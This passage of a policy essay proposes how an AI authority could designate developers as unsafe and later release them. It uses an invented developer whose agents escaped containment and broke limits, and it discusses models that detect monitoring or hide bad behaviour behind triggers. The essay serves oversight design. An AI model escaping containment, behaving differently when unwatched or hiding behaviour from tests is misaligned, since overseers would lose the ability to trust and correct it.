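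Funding the assessors is also difficult. METR relies on donations and took no payment from Anthropic for the study, though it received free use of the company's models. Transluce is not taking payment from OpenAI either, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. These arrangements keep the assessors' income independent of their findings, but they leave charity to pay for checking some of the world's richest companies. For a release decision, the authority could charge Quillon a fee and hire the verifier itself. Quillon could object to a verifier that works for a rival, but it couldn't choose one or threaten to end the contract. Even a public body needs independent review. The July incident happened during the AI Security Institute's own tests, and the institute is giving METR the transcripts to review.

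### When nobody knows how to fix the model

Suppose Quillon builds more convincing tests and finds that its model breaks its limits in 1 task in 200. Quillon retrains the model twice, but the rate barely changes. Neither Quillon nor the verifiers know what else to try.

The authority could keep the fourth condition and wait for better methods. Quillon would then have little reason to spend money on the other five, because meeting them would bring no relief. Lowering the pass mark to 1 in 100 would be worse, because the authority would be declaring the problem solved at a rate it had considered too dangerous. Pressing for a fix could also leave the problem hidden. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns in its subtitle that common interventions can hide a model's bad behaviour behind particular triggers. The retrained model might then pass every test that lacks the trigger.

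Restricted use offers a way forward, because the harm depends on what the model can reach as well as on what it tries to do. Järviniemi and colleagues consider it essential to secure the test environment and monitor the agents, since good behaviour by the model is only one protection. The authority could therefore offer Quillon a restricted release once it has met the other five conditions, with containment met in full:

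- The agents work only in environments with no outside connection, or a person approves each action that reaches beyond them.
- Quillon does not offer the agents for hacking tasks.
- Verifiers repeat the containment attacks whenever Quillon introduces a more capable model.

Verifiers can check these restrictions much sooner than they can establish how a model would behave when it detects no monitoring. The arrangement also rewards Quillon for partial progress, which the grey list never does for a country. California used a similar approach when it let Cruise keep testing with human safety drivers and let Waymo keep carrying passengers on ordinary streets.

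Restrictions work only while the developer controls the model. If Quillon has published the weights, anyone can run a copy without the restrictions. Human approval can also fail if one employee has to approve 2,000 actions a shift and stops checking them properly, so verifiers should insert some harmful-looking requests and count how many the employee approves. Some models may be too dangerous even in a closed environment, because a more capable agent may find a way out that the specialists missed. In that case the authority should keep the model out of use.

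The public notice should call this a restricted release and list the fourth condition as still unmet, so that a hospital buying Quillon's software doesn't mistake it for full clearance. It should also state what would end the restrictions, such as passing the original trials with a test the model can't reliably recognise. Quillon would then still have a reason to find a fix. If another laboratory found one first, the authority could require Quillon to try it.

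## Who should decide on release, how fast, and with what follow-up?

A developer will pay for real safeguards only if they improve its chance of release enough to justify their cost. Let V be the value of release to the developer, c the cost of a proper fix, q the chance of release after a proper fix, and r the chance of release after a cosmetic one, such as a new policy that nobody follows. A cosmetic fix costs almost nothing.

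On average, a proper fix is then worth qV − c to the developer and a cosmetic effort is worth rV. The developer does better by reforming only if

(q − r)V > c

The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate the formula.

| Situation | V | c | q | r | (q − r)V | Does reform pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority usually tells real fixes from cosmetic ones | 100 | 30 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 70 | Yes |
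| Authority often gets it wrong | 100 | 30 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 20 | No |
| Authority is never fooled but seldom releases anyone | 100 | 30 | 0.3 | 0 | 30 | No, it only breaks even |
| Authority is reliable, but customers stay away after release | 40 | 30 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 28 | No |

The last row shows the effect of stigma. Listed countries seem to regain only 40 to 70 percent of their lost capital inflows when they are delisted. If a developer regained only 40 percent of its lost business, it would have no reason to reform even under a reliable authority.

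Delay also lowers V. Suppose the 100 comes from earning 5 a month on a model that will be obsolete in 20 months. If the authority takes a year to decide, only eight months of sales remain, and release is worth 40.

The formula is for a developer that applies once. A developer that can apply repeatedly may try the cosmetic effort first. Under the reliable authority, reforming at once is worth 0.9 × 100 − 30 = 60, while trying the cosmetic effort and reforming only if it fails is worth 20 + 0.8 × 60 = 68. A waiting period after a failed application can make reforming at once the better choice. If the wait reduces the value of a later release to 85, trying the cosmetic effort first is worth about 57, less than the 60 from reforming at once.

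### A threat needs a promise

An authority can raise V by making designation more painful, but a harsher threat may also make the developer doubt that reform will bring release. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, calls this the assurance dilemma. A government that makes its threats more credible tends to make its promise not to punish a compliant target less credible. A target that expects punishment either way has no reason to comply. This may help explain why American threats have succeeded only 18 to 31 percent of the time, depending on the estimate.

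Pauly gives the example of Iraq, which destroyed its banned weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War but never fully disclosed them. Its leaders gradually concluded that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and chose defiance. When Hegseth called Anthropic's designation final, he likewise made the threat sound firmer and the promise of release weaker.

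Pauly describes several reasons for a target's distrust, and an AI authority could address each of them. If one penalty covers several demands, the target may doubt that meeting some of them will bring any relief, so the authority should tie each restriction to particular conditions. If several governments apply pressure, one may continue after another has settled, so the authority should find out early which other bodies will lift their restrictions.

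A target may also fear that a confession will lead to new demands. In 2003 American and British officials showed Libya intelligence from inside the smuggling network that supplied its nuclear programme, to convince Muammar Qaddafi that they already knew most of what he could confess. An AI authority could show a developer its evidence before asking for a full account of an incident.

Qaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear weapons programme, and eight years later British and American aircraft helped to overthrow him. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* argues that a promise's credibility depends partly on whether whoever makes it has a reputation for restraint. An authority that reopens a settled case on weak grounds may therefore discourage the next developer from reforming.

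Pauly's main cases all concern nuclear programmes, where no court could hold the stronger side to a bargain. An AI authority can make its promise of release more credible by setting the conditions in a decision that a court can enforce.

### Regulator, panel or court

A single regulator knows the case and can act quickly, as Italy's did when it let ChatGPT return after four weeks. But the officials who designated a developer may resist releasing it if release looks like admitting a mistake, or rush to release it to claim a success.

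A panel can combine engineers, security specialists and lawyers, and is harder for one official to control. But it is slower, and few people understand the most advanced models without having worked for a company that builds them.

A court is more independent but poorly placed to judge whether a safeguard works. It can stop an unlawful restriction quickly, as Judge Lin did for Anthropic, but her final ruling came five months later (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

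The best arrangement is probably for a regulator to designate developers as unsafe, a separate panel to decide on release, and a court to hear appeals. The United Nations uses a similar arrangement for its sanctions list of people and groups linked to Islamic State and al-Qaeda. A committee of the Security Council's 15 members decides who goes on the list, and anyone listed can ask an independent ombudsperson, appointed by the Secretary-General, to consider their removal. In 2011 the Council decided that if the ombudsperson recommended removal, the committee would need consensus to keep the name on the list.

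By May 2024 the committee had never overturned one of the ombudsperson's recommendations, according to the United Nations. By that September, 71 of 102 completed requests had succeeded, according to the UN's *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024). People with strong cases are more likely to apply, so this success rate does not mean that 70 percent of the whole list should come off.

The ombudsperson depends on governments for evidence, and in the two cases completed in the preceding six months, seven governments did not reply. An AI release panel should have its own power to demand evidence, from the regulator as well as the developer. A separate panel must learn a case that the regulator already knows, but the extra work seems worthwhile to get a fresh look.

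### How many votes should release take?

Disagreement tends to keep a country on the list under FATF's consensus rule, but it tends to get a name removed under the UN's rule for cases where the ombudsperson recommends removal. A majority vote avoids deadlock but may release a developer despite well-founded objections.

Suppose a panel has five members who judge independently. Each has a 95 percent chance of voting to release a developer that has reformed, and a 30 percent chance of voting to release one that has made only cosmetic changes.

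| Votes needed | Reformed developer's chance (q) | Cosmetic developer's chance (r) | q − r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 99.9% | 16.3% | 83.6 points |
| Four of five | 97.7% | 3.1% | 94.7 points |
| All five | 77.4% | 0.2% | 77.1 points |

In this example, requiring four of the five votes gives the developer the strongest reason to reform. If one member is biased and always votes no, a reformed developer has an 81 percent chance of release under this rule, but no chance if the vote must be unanimous. An authority might still demand unanimity for a model that could cause a catastrophe. Extra votes help less if all the members rely on the same misleading test, since they will then make the same mistake.

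Some existing rules allow a veto but let it be appealed. The US Entity List, run by the Commerce Department's BIS, requires a unanimous committee vote to remove a company. But under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, an agency that disagrees with the result can take the case to more senior officials, who can decide by majority, and eventually to the President. One agency's objection may therefore only delay a removal. The listed company cannot escalate the case itself.

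FATF monitors some countries more closely without listing them. It normally approves their progress reports in writing unless at least two other delegations raise concerns about the same part of the analysis. Requiring a second objector on an AI panel would be a simple way to stop one hostile member from forcing a long debate.

### What if the authority misses its deadline?

Without a deadline, an authority can keep a developer designated by doing nothing. The strictest remedy is default release, in which the designation ends automatically if the authority doesn't decide in time. This puts the burden of delay on the authority, which can act to reduce the delay.

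If developers were released automatically whenever inspectors missed a deadline, a dangerous model could return to use just because inspectors were ill. Developers would also benefit from sending tens of thousands of pages of evidence the week before the deadline.

The UN Security Council removes names by default only where there is already little dispute. If the government that proposed a name asks for its removal, the name comes off the list after a fixed period unless all 15 committee members want to keep it or the question goes to the full Council.

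An AI authority could use default release when it misses a deadline for ruling on low-risk conditions, such as publishing a privacy notice. If it misses a deadline for ruling on dangerous abilities, the case should go to a more senior body with its own short deadline. The clock should start when the developer has submitted everything on a published list, and the authority should have perhaps ten days to point out anything missing. Long tests, such as six months of normal work under supervision, should finish before the clock starts.

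### Who has to prove what?

The developer should have to prove that it has met the conditions for its release, because it has the logs, the staff and the model. But the authority should first have to prove the weakness behind each condition, as well as any new concern it raises later. Otherwise a developer could spend years disproving one suspicion after another.

Security exclusions need a different rule, because a developer can't prove that no foreign government will ever put pressure on it. The authority should have to justify the exclusion again at every review. The UN committee for the al-Qaeda list must consider whether names it has not reviewed for three years still belong there. If no relevant government answers the committee's questions within three years, the chair can propose removing the name.

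An authority that refuses release should name the unmet condition and explain why the evidence fell short. The UN Security Council (2024) requires committee members to give reasons as soon as they object to a removal. The authority should also keep its reasons current. The UN's ombudsperson has repeatedly asked the committee to update its published grounds for listing after each review, so that people who apply again aren't answering old allegations.

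The main argument against giving full reasons is that they could reveal a security hole or an intelligence source. When the European Commission is considering a fine under the AI Act, it can show unredacted documents to named lawyers and technical experts from outside the developer, who are barred from passing on what they read. In exceptional cases it can withhold documents even from them. A similar rule would let outside lawyers and experts test secret evidence on a designated developer's behalf without showing its engineers a rival's code.

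An appeal should be able to produce a new decision by a set date. If a court can only annul a faulty refusal and send the case back, a developer might win and still wait another year. The restrictions should normally stay in force during the appeal, unless the court finds they are probably unlawful or much broader than the danger requires.

### Relief in stages

In 2018 the US Federal Reserve issued an order capping Wells Fargo at its existing size, after scandals in which the bank had mistreated customers. To get the cap removed, the bank had to improve its governance and risk management and complete an outside review of the improvements. The Federal Reserve (2025) lifted the cap in June 2025, but the rest of the order stayed in place until March 2026, when the Federal Reserve (2026) announced that the bank had shown its improvement programme was effective and had completed two outside reviews.

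Wells Fargo's shares surged when the Fed lifted the bank's asset cap, according to Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Asset Cap Lifted by Fed, Paving Way for Growth* (2025), which suggests that even partial release was worth a lot.

Staged relief helps most when one condition may be impossible to meet. Suppose Quillon, the invented developer whose agents escaped, has only a 20 percent chance of full release because nobody knows how to fix its model's behaviour. If full release is worth 100, the expected gain from a real effort is 20, even if a cosmetic effort never works. That is less than the 30 a real effort costs. Now suppose the five achievable conditions cost 20 to meet and earn relief worth 50, with a 0.9 chance of success for a real effort (q) and 0.2 for a cosmetic one (r). The expected gain from a real effort is then 35, which exceeds the cost, so Quillon has a reason to meet those five conditions.

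Quillon might stop there, so the authority should hold back something valuable, such as permission to sell agents for hacking tasks, until Quillon meets the last condition. It should also lift each restriction only when the safeguards that replace it are working.

An emergency suspension has to start before most of the evidence is available. It could expire after 30 days unless the release panel renews it, which would keep it from becoming a designation without conditions. A developer might stall until the suspension expires, so failing to hand over evidence should be a ground for renewal.

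### Does release cover the next model?

Whether release covers a developer's later models should depend on the condition being verified. Release that covers only the tested model may be of little use by the time it is granted, but if it covers everything the developer builds later, the authority is vouching for models nobody has seen. Quillon's ability to stop its agents within 15 minutes belongs to the company and its staff, so evidence of it can carry over to a new model with an occasional drill. Evidence about how a model behaves should not carry over to a much more capable one.

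A developer with a long clean record could earn permission to launch new models while the repeat tests are still running. American export rules give some foreign buyers a trusted status, and BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748* requires a unanimous vote to grant it but only a majority to withdraw it. The same voting rule would suit AI developers, since wrongly trusting one could do more harm than making it wait a few extra weeks.

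### After release

AI models change too quickly for an authority to wait years before checking a released developer again, as FATF usually does with countries. How long monitoring lasts should depend on how often the original fault would cause incidents. If an unrepaired fault causes an incident about once every four months on average, a year of monitoring would miss it only about 5 percent of the time, but three months would miss it nearly half the time.

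The release decision should list the events that would reopen the case. These could include a repeat of the original failure, a failed surprise test, a required safeguard being switched off, or the discovery that the developer hid evidence. Automatic redesignation after every incident would be predictable, but it would tempt developers not to report incidents. A reported incident should therefore lead to a quick review in which the developer can explain what happened. Restrictions could return at once if the developer concealed the incident.

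Other people also need to know that the designation is over. The UN secretariat must notify the relevant governments within three days of a removal from the al-Qaeda list, and those governments are supposed to tell the person concerned. An AI authority should keep a public register and send the release notice to everyone who received the original designation, including cloud providers and foreign regulators. Contracts could refer to the register, so that a ban on using a designated developer's models ends when the developer is removed from it.

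Other authorities may have their own reasons to keep their restrictions, as South Korea's ministries did with DeepSeek. But the releasing authority can ask each of them to state whether its restriction remains and why, perhaps within 30 days. This would raise V by preventing restrictions from staying in place only because nobody remembered to lift them.

### Does an exit path invite capture?

The more release is worth, the more a developer will pay to influence the decision. Suppose release is worth 100, and lobbying that costs 10 raises the chance of release after a cosmetic effort from 0.2 to 0.75. The cosmetic effort is then worth 75 − 10 = 65, more than the 60 from real reform. Even an honest authority may hurry if thousands of businesses are waiting for a model to return. Permanent designation would at least avoid these pressures, because there would be no release decision to influence.

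A designation without a formal exit process can still end informally, as the June 2026 restrictions on two Anthropic models did. When officials can lift a restriction at their discretion, the developer has a strong incentive to lobby them, and outsiders have no published standard for judging the decision.

Published conditions make favouritism easier to detect, but they don't prevent it, as the UAE's removal from the grey list suggests. The authority could also publish its votes and its meetings with the developer, have the verifier score the tests before officials see the application, and bar panel members from working for the developer for several years afterwards.

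Wells Fargo's asset cap lasted more than seven years, which shows that an authority can keep a costly restriction in place until its conditions are met. Better Markets' *The Fed removed the asset cap imposed on Wells Fargo* (2025) recalls that Janet Yellen, who chaired the Federal Reserve in 2018, had publicly tied the bank's growth to its ability to expand safely, so anyone could hold her successors to that standard. But the bank kept operating under the cap, and customers who wanted more than it could provide could go to other banks. A government that relies on one developer's model for essential work would find a seven-year wait much harder, so it should arrange a second supplier before it needs to designate the first.
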